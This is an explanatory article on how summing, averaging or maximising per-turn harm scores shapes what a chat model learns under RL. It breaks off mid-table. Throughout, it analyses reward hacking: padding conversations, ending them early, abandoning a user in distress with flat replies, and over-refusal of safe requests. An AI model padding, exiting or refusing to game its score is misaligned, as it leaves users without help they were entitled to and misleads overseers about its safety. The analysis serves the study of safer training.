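# What a language model learns when a conversation's harm score becomes its training target

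## From scored turns to a training target

People who test AI chat models for safety often want one number for a whole conversation. They commonly rate the harm in each of the model's replies, then add up the ratings, average them or take the worst. Developers can use the result to report how a model behaves. They can also train the model to produce more of whatever scores well. The choice of formula matters a great deal in training, because a conversation can earn a good score for reasons that have little to do with safety. It can end early, consist only of refusals, or surround one harmful reply with many harmless ones.

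### How a judge scores a turn

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A harm score is a number from 0 (harmless) to 1 (severely harmful) that a judge gives to one turn. The judge can be a person, but training needs so many scores that the judge is usually another language model or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories).

The scales in published work are coarser than that. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the judge considers how likely and how severe the harm is, then gives a whole number from 0 (negligible) to 3 (high). *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which simulates users with delusions, uses two scales from 0 to 2, one for how far a reply confirms the delusion and another for how far it helps with something dangerous. Dividing by the top mark converts any of these scales to harm scores between 0 and 1, but it treats the levels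 as evenly spaced. On the four-level scale, two "low" replies then add up to exactly one "moderate" reply, though they may not do the same damage. Sums and averages depend on this spacing, while ranking two conversations by their worst turn depends only on the order of the levels.

Judges also need context, since a reply like "yes, double it" means nothing alone. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) gives its judge the three previous turns and has it rate only the final exchange, while *The Psychogenic Machine* provides the whole conversation up to the reply. A judge that sees only a few turns can miss harm that a user has pieced together from earlier ones.

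### Why the whole conversation

Models that refuse a harmful request at first often comply later. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three models on two harmful prompts. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for the same harmful goal, and a classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and prompt, 85–100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of 51st replies. The share of safe replies fell in all six combinations of model and prompt. Two prompts are too few to show how common the decline is, and the classifier may have judged late replies more harshly because of the hostile text before them.

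Splitting a harmful project into steps has a similar effect. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) compares a single request that states the whole goal with a simulated conversation that works towards it in stages. Between the single request and the conversation, the benchmark's harm score rose from 9.85% to 86.36% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.76% to 42.42% for Qwen3-4B and from 0% to 14.39% for GPT-5-mini. The benchmark includes only goals that break naturally into at least three stages, so these figures don't describe ordinary chat.

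Longer conversations can also become harmful without a malicious user. In tests of AI tutors, *SafeTutors* (2026) found average harm rates 6 to 11 percentage points higher over several turns than in single replies, depending on the school subject. A test that stops at the first reply will therefore miss a lot of harm, although one category, informational harm, fell from 60.5% to 11.9% over several turns.

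### Sum, mean and maximum

Write h₁, h₂, …, hₙ for the harm scores of a conversation with n turns. An aggregation rule is the formula that turns these n numbers into one conversation score. The three simplest are:

- sum: S = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ, which can run from 0 to n;
- mean: M = S / n, which stays between 0 and 1;
- maximum: X = max(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ), which also stays between 0 and 1.

A sum suits harm or suspicion that builds up. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for catching attacks spread over many messages, subtracts the level of risk typical of benign conversations from each turn's risk and adds the result to a running total. It never lets the total drop below zero, and it raises an alarm once the total reaches a threshold.

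The mean puts long and short conversations on the same scale, but it can miss sustained bad behaviour. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) proves for attack detection that if every turn has the same score s, the average is s, however many turns there are. With an alarm set at 0.7, a user could keep up behaviour that scores 0.5 for a thousand turns and never set it off.

The argument for the maximum is that one dangerous reply can spoil an otherwise good conversation. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, make that argument, and they blend the worst turn with the average in a single training reward. (They score quality instead of harm, so their minimum plays the part of the maximum here.)

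A small example shows how the rules come apart. A user asks a chat model for help with losing weight. The first two replies explain how the body uses energy. The third suggests a calorie target that is somewhat too low, and the judge gives it 0.2. The fourth is a harmless shopping list. The fifth sets out a long fast that could injure the user, and scores 0.8. The sixth is a recipe. The harm scores are therefore 0, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.8 and 0. They add up to 1.0, their mean is 1.0 / 6 = 0.167, and their maximum is 0.8. Here is what happens to each score when the conversation changes:

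| Conversation | Turns | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 1.0 | 0.167 | 0.8 |
| The model stops after turn 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model adds 14 harmless turns | 20 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| The model lapses again, at 0.8, in turn 6 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Stopping after turn 2 earns a perfect score under every rule because nothing harmful has happened yet, but the user doesn't get the shopping list or the recipe. The 14 extra turns cut the mean by 70%, even though the user still has the fasting plan, and don't change the sum or the maximum. A second dangerous reply adds 0.8 to the sum and nearly doubles the mean but doesn't change the maximum.

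### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next reply given the conversation so far. A rollout is one complete conversation that the policy generates during training, usually with a simulated user, and that the judge then scores. Since low harm is good, the trainer flips the sign, so the reward is minus the sum, mean or maximum of the harm scores.

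One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Hu and colleagues use. It generates several rollouts from the same starting point and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Training then makes replies in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely. A further term penalises the policy for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

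Suppose the four conversations in the table form such a group, and the reward is minus the mean. The rewards are −0.167, 0, −0.05 and −0.3, and their average is −0.129. The conversation that stops early is 0.129 above the average and the padded one is 0.079 above it, so training makes both more likely. The original is 0.038 below the average and the double lapse is 0.171 below it, so training makes both less likely. Training applies the same difference to every reply in a rollout, so the padded conversation makes the dangerous fasting plan more likely along with its harmless turns. In this group, the other two conversations that contain the plan have a stronger effect in the opposite direction, but a different sample of rollouts could make the plan more likely overall.

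A score is a training target whenever a developer uses it to reward behaviour during training, to choose which sample conversations a model learns to imitate, or to decide which version of the model to keep or release.

An evaluator who averages the harm in a thousand conversations may get a misleading figure, but this doesn't change the model. If long conversations dilute their lapses, the evaluator can also report the maximum. When the same average is used as a reward, diluted lapses score better than undiluted ones, so training makes them more common. The average then improves again, and as it does, it may become a less reliable measure of safety.

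Training on whole conversations still has good reasons behind it. Hu and colleagues tested a small vision-language model after safety training on single prompts with a method called TIS. It passed 73% of single-prompt safety tests and 27% of multi-turn ones. The tests and their pass marks differed, so the two rates are only roughly comparable, but the gap suggests that good behaviour on isolated prompts does not automatically carry over to conversations.

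### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score without making the improvement it was meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gap between the true objective and the proxy reward. The true objective is what the developers want, which nobody can observe directly, and the proxy reward is the number that training uses in its place. The survey connects reward hacking with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

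A test in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) shows the gap between a proxy reward and the true reward. The model answers multiple-choice exam questions, some of which contain a hint. On those questions, the proxy reward gives a point for the hinted answer, and the true reward gives a point for the correct one. When the hint is wrong, a model that follows it earns the proxy point but not the true one.

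Definitions vary in strictness. Wang and colleagues cite a formal version in which optimising the proxy must make the true result worse. The padded conversation in the table meets only the looser definition, because padding lowers its mean by 70% but leaves the harm to the user unchanged. The mean falls even when the judge scores all 20 turns correctly, as it did here, so the problem is in the formula and better judges cannot fix it.

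*Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people also commonly use the term for a model that cheats on a task in its prompt, for instance by rewriting the tests that its code has to pass. A model can do that even if no training reward encouraged it. With conversation scores, the concern is that the model exploits its training reward, and nobody can diagnose that from a transcript without knowing what the reward was.

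### Incentive, learned behaviour and harm

"Averaging harm teaches models to pad their conversations, and users suffer for it" makes three claims that each need separate evidence: the score rewards padding, training produces padding, and padding harms users.

Comparing the score with and without a behaviour, as in the table, shows whether the score rewards it. This is arithmetic, so no experiment can overturn the result, but the result holds only for the conversations compared. Six harmless and helpful turns also score 0 under all three rules, so stopping early scores better than a conversation with a lapse but the same as a good one.

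Whether training produces the behaviour depends on what the model already does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an exact formula for this. A training step multiplies each conversation's probability by some factor w. For any trait that one can read off a conversation, such as ending within two turns, the step changes the trait's average level by the covariance of w and the trait. A trait therefore spreads when the conversations that show it gain more probability than the rest.

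They checked this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, and they varied how strongly another trait correlated with quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. If no answer showed the trait, it could not change. In a language model, training on one reply also shifts the probability of similar replies that never came up. But if a model rarely ends a conversation on its own, training has little to reinforce, even if ending early would score well.

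We also can't infer a model's motive from its incentive. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it and does not automatically become the model's goal. A model could learn to pad its conversations out of something like habit, with no notion of a harm score. No published experiment seems to have trained the same chat model separately on the sum, mean and maximum of its turn scores and compared the results. The evidence on what training produces comes from other settings, such as mathematical reasoning and simple simulated environments, and from safety training that used one particular reward.

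Conclusions about harm to users require a further inference. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used a language model to rate replies from real health conversations in four countries, and treats the ratings as measures of risk, not of realised harm, because the judge was not a clinician. Claims about the side effects of training need at least as much caution. Ending the weight-loss conversation after turn 2 might protect a user who was about to ask for a dangerous fast, but it could just as well abandon someone who had already started one and needed to hear that it was unsafe. Both conversations would score 0, so telling them apart requires evidence about what the user needed and what happened next.

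## Summed harm and ending the conversation early

When the reward is minus the sum of the harm scores, a model can never gain by continuing a conversation. Each further turn adds a number between 0 and 1 to the sum, so it either lowers the reward or leaves it unchanged. Ending the conversation therefore gives a higher reward on average if there is any chance that a later reply will score above 0.

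Suppose a conversation has ten turns left, each with an expected harm of 0.05. That could be because one reply in 20 would score 1, or because the subject itself leads the judge to score every reply 0.05. In both cases, continuing adds 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the expected total harm, and ending the conversation now avoids it. Ten turns with low expected harm therefore count for more than half as much as the dangerous fasting plan in the weight-loss conversation, which scored 0.8.

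If that conversation and its three variants again form a group, their average reward is now −0.95. Only the version that stops after turn 2 has a higher reward, so GRPO would make that version more likely and the other three less likely.

### Moving the zero point

The zero point, the score of a turn that does neither good nor harm, is 0 when the training target is minus the summed harm. That is also the best score a turn can get. A developer who notices that the model keeps ending conversations early might add a credit of 0.1 for every turn. Each turn in the ten-turn example then scores 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so staying gains 0.5 instead of losing 0.5. In general, k more turns with expected harm h and credit c per turn add k(c − h) to the score. If c is larger than h, the model gets the highest score by keeping the user talking for as long as possible.

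| Conversation | Turns | Minus the sum | With a credit of 0.1 per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| The model stops after turn 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The model adds 14 harmless turns | 20 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| The model lapses again, at 0.8, in turn 6 | 6 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| Six harmless, useful turns | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |

With the credit, six good turns score better than two. But a 20-turn conversation that includes the fasting plan scores better still, because the credit from eight harmless turns is enough to offset one reply with a harm score of 0.8.

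No single credit suits every conversation either. Suppose the expected harm per turn is 0.05 in a chat about recipes and 0.3 in a conversation with a suicidal user. With a credit of 0.1 per turn, ten more turns are worth 0.5 in the recipe chat and −2.0 in the conversation with the suicidal user. The model would score best by prolonging the recipe chat and ending the conversation with the suicidal user.

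All of this depends on conversations having different lengths. If every rollout has ten turns, the credit adds the same 1.0 to each reward, GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average, and the advantages stay the same.

### A theorem about agents that seek their own end

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general version of this result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In each cycle, their agent chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward. It picks the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight. Death means that the agent receives no further observations, so it can't act again. The probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of dying.

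Theorem 8 concerns an agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment. If rewards are bounded and always negative, and at least one available action leads to certain death, the agent will take a fatal action immediately. The proof is that no rewards arrive after death, so a fatal action has an expected total of 0, while any other action leaves some chance of a negative reward and therefore has an expected total below 0.

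Theorem 7 covers the reverse case, in which the agent avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some action leads to a total reward above 0. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can thus turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one, even though it still ranks the outcomes in which it survives the same way. This happens because, by Theorem 5, dying has exactly the same value for this kind of agent as entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, and that implicit 0 doesn't change when the designer shifts the other rewards. If the designer adds an explicit end state with its own reward, that reward can be shifted with the others.

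A chat that the model can close fits the theorem's setting quite well, with closing as the fatal action and the negated harm scores as rewards. But harm scores can be exactly 0, whereas the theorem needs rewards below 0, so a model that is certain to stay harmless gains nothing by closing the chat. The agent in the theorem also knows its environment and calculates the best action. A chat model under training does neither, and GRPO only reinforces sampled responses that scored well. Martin and colleagues warn that computable agents may behave differently from the idealised agents they study.

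They also study an agent that has to learn about its environment as it acts. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that the environment is safe, since it can never observe its own death. Training on conversations doesn't have this problem, because the training program records the conversations that ended early, compares their scores with those of the others and adjusts the model accordingly.

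### Survival bias and termination bias

Researchers ran into the same problem by accident in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from examples of an expert performing it, without access to the true reward. One popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a second program, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a given action came from the expert. The learner gets a higher reward for actions with a higher D. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. With either formula, the learner's reward is 0 after an episode ends.

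Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, describe two biases. Positive rewards create a survival bias, in which the learner delays finishing to collect more reward. Negative rewards create a termination bias, in which it ends the episode as fast as it can. The paper illustrates survival bias with an idealized case in which the discriminator gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for any other. The learner follows the expert until the last step and then loops, alternating a wrong action with a right one. If a reward is worth γ times as much for each step it is delayed, looping forever yields more reward than finishing whenever γ is greater than 1 − γ², or above about 0.62. Practical systems use values of γ close to 1.

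They then tested both formulas in small grid worlds. With the positive reward, the learner reached the goal in 3% of episodes in an empty room and in none of the episodes in four harder worlds. The negative reward succeeded every time in the empty room, but so did a constant penalty per step that contained no information about the expert. Reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode, so the incentive to end it early was enough. In another world, the learner had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red one was still closed. The constant penalty never succeeded there. The negative reward reached 83% with a working discriminator, so a good signal about the task can largely overcome the bias toward ending early. These rates come from three training runs with 20 episodes each.

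*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) isolates the bias with two still simpler environments, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, based on an example by Kostrikov and colleagues. Each has three states. The learner can move back and forth between two of them until ten steps have passed, or enter the third, which ends the episode. Every state is worth +1 in EarlyTerm+, so staying is best, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so leaving is best. The GAIL learner has no access to these values and learns only from an expert's example.

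Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL 15 times each. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm−, while the third did the opposite. Each implementation had a built-in bias toward staying or leaving, and appeared competent when that bias suited the task. A method that learns from comparisons between pairs of clips matched the expert in some runs and did no better than chance in others. The clips it compared were of equal length and every state had the same value, so the comparisons contained no information about whether to stop.

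In both studies the learner had only a handful of possible actions and tried them many thousands of times. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) studies something closer to a practical system, a model trained to navigate simulated app screens. That model learned to end tasks early to gain reward. These results show that training can teach a learner to end early, but not how easily a chat model would learn to do so, because none of the learners held conversations.

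### What has to be true of a chat model

For a chat model, the argument needs three premises:

- The model can influence how long the conversation lasts.
- The score includes nothing that happens to the user after the conversation ends.
- No reward for helpfulness outweighs the harm score that leaving saves.

A model can affect a conversation's length only if the training loop doesn't fix the number of turns. Even then, training can reinforce leaving only if the model sometimes leaves on its own. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, measured how often models do this. They had three open-weight models continue real logged conversations and let them leave by using a tool, writing a special phrase or answering a direct question about whether they wanted to. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. The logs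 contained another model's replies, which seemed to encourage leaving, and some of the exits were false alarms. Correcting for both lowers the estimate to between 0.06% and 7%.

Those rates are high enough for training to reinforce early exits. If each rollout has a 7% chance of an early exit, 44% of groups of eight rollouts will contain at least one. At 0.06%, about one group in 200 will, but a training run may include many thousands of groups. A model without an exit tool would presumably exit early less often.

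The premise about what happens afterwards holds almost automatically in training with simulated users, because the simulation ends with their last message. If the model drops the weight-loss conversation after turn 2 and the user finds a dangerous fast somewhere else, no turn records it. Real users do leave data after a conversation ends. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model at Meta on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they mention whether someone comes back the next day as a possible signal, but caution that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict from a model's replies.

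The premise about helpfulness is the easiest for developers to make false, because most of them already reward helpfulness. In the ten-turn example, a model scores higher by staying if each useful turn earns more than 0.05. If the expected harm is 0.3 per turn, the reward has to be above 0.3, so early exits should persist longest in the riskiest conversations. If the reward is an average over the turns that took place, a model that gives two excellent replies and then exits earns the maximum helpfulness reward. Leaving early lowers the reward only if helpfulness is summed over turns, or if the judge scores whether the user got what they came for.

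Han and colleagues' experiment is the closest case in a chat model, although they rewarded something quite different from low harm. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart emoji, which users often give when ending a conversation on a friendly note. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on this prediction. In a live test, the versions with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0. They also said goodbye more often and asked fewer follow-up questions. The rate of "bye" in replies rose from 0.72% to 2% and 2.8% as the weight increased. When trained hard enough for hearts, the model repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

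Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 in all three versions, more than twice the largest weight on hearts, but this did not prevent the goodbyes. One likely reason is that each reward applied to its own set of prompts. On the prompts where training rewarded hearts, an unhelpful goodbye lost no helpfulness reward. Han and colleagues propose fixing this with a helpfulness constraint. Their result supports the claim that training can make a chat model close conversations more often when closing lines score well. We can't tell from it how strongly summed harm would have this effect, or whether their users left sooner.

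### Leaving a user in distress

A model can end a conversation in several ways, some of which look reasonable in a transcript. Suppose the user in the weight-loss conversation writes, in the third message, that they haven't eaten for four days and don't much care what happens to them. A patient conversation might take ten more turns, and the judge would score some clumsy replies as somewhat harmful, for an expected total harm of 0.5. The analysis that follows is derived from the scoring rule, as no experiment seems to have tested it on users in distress.

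The model could use a tool to end the chat. The summed harm score would stay at 0, but the user would be cut off when they most need help. The developer can at least count these exits and check what the user wrote just before each one.

The model could also give the number of a crisis line. This may well be the best thing to do, and a judge would normally score it as harmless. But giving the number and offering to keep talking while the user decides whether to call is very different from giving it and saying that the conversation can't continue. Both replies score 0, but only the abrupt one avoids the ten turns in which something might go wrong, so a summed score would favour it. An audit that checks whether the model mentioned a crisis line would also pass it, even though the user might not call or might have called already.

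Finally, the model could reply in a way that makes the user give up. Three flat, nearly identical messages of sympathy would probably be enough. None of them would contain anything harmful, and in the log the user would appear to have chosen to stop writing. Of the ways to end a conversation early, this would be the hardest to detect after release. The model can learn it in training only if the simulated user can lose patience. Many simulated users send the next message regardless, so an off-putting reply doesn't end the conversation or lower its summed harm.

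A model can also leave a conversation without refusing, so a developer who monitors only refusals would miss some exits. In Ensign and colleagues' tests on real conversations, models left without refusing in up to 13% of cases. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to break a model's safety training, made refusals rarer and exits more common. With jailbreaks, some models left without refusing on up to 34% of a set of difficult single prompts, compared with 0–2% normally.

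### When ending a conversation is right

One objection is that some conversations should end. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a chat. According to The Independent's *Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot can now end conversations if it is distressed*, the company intended this for rare and extreme cases in which a user persists with abuse or harmful requests. Claude had shown a pattern of apparent distress in such conversations during testing, and Anthropic wanted to give it a way to leave them, although the company was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status.

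Ensign and colleagues report that Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user and an explicit warning. It must never do so when the user may be suicidal, in a mental health crisis or at risk of violence. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), the user can open a new chat straight away.

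Anthropic has since updated its usage policy to ban sustained and needless cruelty by users towards its models, effective 12 November 2026. The ban doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or model testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Ending the conversation is still the main way to enforce the ban. Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users.

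A summed harm score gives Claude little reason to leave an abusive conversation. If the judge scores only Claude's side and Claude keeps refusing, each refusal scores 0, so leaving doesn't lower the total. Leaving lowers the expected total when Claude is likely to do harm itself by continuing, however polite the user is. A conversation with a distressed person who asks careful questions about fasting could easily have a higher expected score than one with a user who types insults for an hour.

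The two kinds of exit overlap when a user keeps pressing for something harmful. Salmani and Lewis found that models gave far fewer safe replies late in such conversations than at the start. If a model is about to give in, ending the conversation both protects people and improves the model's score.

Microsoft's Bing Chat could end a conversation when an automated classifier fired, and its instructions told it to stop responding in a confrontation or under tension. Users complained that this happened too often. Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft used the feature mostly to avoid controversial replies. Although Microsoft set these rules deliberately and the model didn't learn them from a harm score, the case is a warning about ending conversations mainly to protect the operator.

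It is often hard to tell from a single transcript whether the model had a justified reason to end the conversation or did so to limit its harm score. An exit is justified if it responds to what the user did, comes after the model has given a warning and tried other responses, and doesn't happen when someone needs urgent help. A model that leaves because of the score should do so more often as the expected harm of the next turns rises, even if the user is cooperative. One could test this with matched conversations in which one user is polite and has a delicate medical problem, and the other is abusive but makes requests that are easy to refuse. If training on summed harm makes the model leave the polite user more often, the score explains its exits much better than any policy on abuse.

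Such a test needs the same model before training as a comparison, because a model can leave conversations early without being trained to avoid a sum of harm scores. Ensign and colleagues saw a Qwen model without this training leave after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, apparently because it had lost confidence in its ability to answer.

### Changing what an exit is worth

One repair is a neutral reward, which can be positive or negative. Jena and colleagues used log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert is above one half, and negative when it is below. In their ideal case, a loop now alternates losses with gains, so finishing is better, and leaving by a wrong exit replaces the last gain with a loss. The neutral reward had the best success rate, or tied for it, in all five grid worlds, with 91% in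 the world with the red and blue doors and between 97% and 100% in the others. Its lead over the negative reward was sometimes small, 97% to 93% in one case, and three training runs are too few to establish such a small lead firmly.

For a chat model, this would mean a positive score for a useful reply, 0 for harmless filler and a negative score for harm. The model then loses the score from future useful replies if it leaves early, and gains nothing from idle chatter. This works much better than a flat credit per turn if the judge can tell useful replies from filler, which is harder than noticing harm. As with the flat credit, though, enough harmless turns can offset a serious harm. If a useful reply earns 0.1, eight of them cancel out the negative score for the dangerous fast. A developer who finds that unacceptable has to penalise serious harm separately.

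Another option is to score the ending itself, much as Martin and colleagues suggest with an explicit end state. If the judge gives 0.8 to an exit that abandons the starving user, leaving now adds 0.8 to the summed harm and staying adds 0.5, so staying is better. The penalty should not be the same for every exit, because most conversations end when the user has what they wanted. Jena and colleagues tested an imitation method that learns one value for the end state. It always succeeded in the empty room. In a world with four doors, where opening any door ended the episode but only the red one counted as success, it succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 97% for the neutral reward. The judge therefore has to consider how a conversation ended and what the user still needed.

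When harm scores are summed, the size of the penalty for leaving also matters. If the worst possible ending scores 1, then 21 more turns at 0.05 each add up to 1.05, and leaving again gives the lower total. In long conversations, the penalty would have to grow with the number of turns the model avoided, which the trainer can only guess.

The most direct fix is to make every training conversation the same length, with the simulated user writing and the model answering until the last turn. Scoring ten turns and counting the missing ones as 0 isn't enough, because a model that stops after turn 2 still gets a perfect sum. When every conversation runs to full length, the model can no longer lower its sum by ending early, and it doesn't matter where the harm scale puts its zero. *GUI Exploration Lab* took a similar approach to its agent's early endings by narrowing the actions the agent could take.

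Requiring all ten turns makes the conversations less realistic. A user who has a shopping list and a recipe by turn 6 must think of four more things to ask, and the model gets no practice in ending a conversation well. After release, its conversations will vary in length, and it may have an exit tool that it never used in training. The model can also still score 0 on all ten turns by declining to help.

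## Refusing everything

Suppose the model answers all six messages in the weight-loss conversation with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." If the judge gives each refusal a harm score of 0, the sum, the mean and the maximum are all 0, the best possible score. The model can therefore get the best score by refusing everything under any of the three rules, or under any other formula that gives its best score when every turn scores 0.

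Like stopping early, refusing only ties with giving six harmless, useful replies, because both get a harm score of 0. But a model that tries to help usually runs some risk of giving a harmful reply. Suppose each of its six replies independently has a 2% chance of scoring 0.8 and otherwise scores 0. The expected sum is 6 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.096, the expected mean is 0.016, and the expected maximum is (1 − 0.98⁶) × 0.8 = 0.091. Refusing reduces all three to 0, so it scores better on average under every rule.

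Over-refusal means declining a request that the model could have answered safely, such as explaining how the body uses energy. A model that refuses to plan a long fast, however, may well be right. Harm scores can push a model into refusing everything only if the judge treats refusals as harmless, the score leaves out the help users lose, and refusing is easy to learn.

### Refusals that do harm

A judge has reason to score a refusal 0, since it contains nothing dangerous. But if a user who has fasted for a week asks how to start eating again, a refusal leaves them to guess, and eating too much too soon can be dangerous. If the judge scored that refusal 0.5, for example, refusing everything would no longer guarantee a score of 0.

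To judge the harm of a refusal, the judge has to consider what the user will do without an answer, which is much harder than spotting dangerous content in a reply. People can also misjudge what helps a user. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues report that some annotators at OpenAI who ranked replies to requests about self-harm preferred those with the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions.

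### Refusing first and answering later

A refusal doesn't necessarily keep the rest of the conversation safe. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 398 requests that look harmful but come from users with harmless aims. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that they are taking a marketing course.

The study covered 14 models. A language model played the user in 5,970 conversations of 4 to 12 messages. In two thirds of them, the user explained the harmless aim at some point. In the rest, the user only pushed back, rephrased the request or made remarks like "I see, okay." A judge rated the harm in each reply from 1 to 5, counting 4 and above as harmful, and each conversation's score was the highest rating among its replies.

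When users explained themselves, the average conversation score was between 3.0 and 3.3, whether the model had begun with a hard refusal, some help or a lot of help. For every model, more conversations contained a harmful reply than began with one. The gap was smallest for Claude Haiku 4.5, with harmful replies in 7.9% of first replies and 12.2% of conversations, and largest for Qwen3-Next-80B, at 9.4% and 65.0%.

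This is a good reason not to judge a model by its first refusal. It is weaker evidence about a model that refuses every turn, because the models in the study refused once and then answered. Part of the increase also comes from the scoring, since a maximum can rise but never fall as a conversation gets longer. The study also uses "hard refusal" loosely, to cover any first reply that gave the user none of the information they needed, including vague or irrelevant replies. A safer first reply still predicted a safer conversation in the study's statistical model.

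### What the user loses

Zheng and colleagues also measured how much help the users got. For each request, they listed useful, harmless pieces of information, 18 on average, and a second judge checked which ones each reply contained. The first replies covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the list, depending on the model. When the user stated the harmless aim in the opening request, coverage rose to between 25.1% and 72.1%, so the models could have given much more help than they did.

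Explaining the aim later also worked, with coverage over the whole conversation reaching 37.0–75.2%. But when users pushed back or rephrased without adding anything new, the replies covered about 7 percentage points less than a model's average reply and were no less harmful.

A sum, mean or maximum of harm scores leaves all of this out. If the trainer adds a reward for help, whether refusing everything still scores better depends on the rule. In the example with a 2% risk per answer, suppose each useful answer earns 0.01, so six answers earn 0.06. That is less than the expected harm under the sum (0.096) or the maximum (0.091), so refusing everything still scores better. Under the mean, the expected harm is only 0.016, so answering scores better. The choice of rule can't remove the shortcut by itself, but it affects how large a reward for help is needed to remove it.

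### How easily models learn to refuse

Chat models rarely leave a conversation on their own, but they often refuse requests, so training has plenty of refusals to reinforce. The same short refusal also fits almost any request, whereas a safe and useful answer has to be different for each one.

This problem goes back at least to 2022, when Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described an earlier assistant that often avoided controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

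A few years later, OpenAI produced a more extreme case. Mu and colleagues trained a reward model, which learns from human rankings to predict how good a reply is, and used it to train a chat model. The chat model refused every safe request in their evaluation set and got a perfect safety score. This happened because only a third of the examples with safe requests included a refusal that annotators had ranked low, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These examples made up 1% of its training data.

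Mu and colleagues then added a low-ranked refusal to every example with a safe request and trained again. In a human evaluation, the new model gave no unsafe replies and answered 84.7% of safe requests. They got a better balance by having a language model check simple statements about each reply, such as whether it refuses or criticises the user, and adding the results directly to the reward. The model trained this way avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of replies and answered 97.0% of safe requests.

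Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. In early experiments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on harmful requests alone and rewarded only safety. The reward soon stopped rising, the replies became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists over-refusal among the main forms of reward hacking in safety questions about images.

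These experiments trained language models for safety, so they are more relevant than the grid worlds in which learners learned to end an episode early. However, none of them used a sum, mean or maximum over a long conversation. If rewarding safe replies to single requests can teach a model to refuse everything, a conversation score built from the same kind of reward probably can too.

### Monitors that block too much

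Over-refusal can also come from a safety system outside the chat model. In their work on harm amplification, Guo and colleagues built TrajSafe, a small language model that monitors a conversation. Before each reply, TrajSafe either does nothing or sends the chat model an instruction, such as to ask what the user is trying to do, leave out certain details, or refuse. The chat model stays unchanged.

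They tested TrajSafe in 132 conversations with malicious users and 146 with harmless ones. The strongest of the existing classifiers they compared it with was GPT-oss-safeguard, which warned the chat model whenever it flagged a message. They also tried a monitor that had instructions but no training. These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B as the chat model:

| Defence | Harmful conversations (malicious users) | Over-refusal (harmless users) | Turns with an intervention, malicious users | Turns with an intervention, harmless users |
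|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.36% | 8.90% | – | – |
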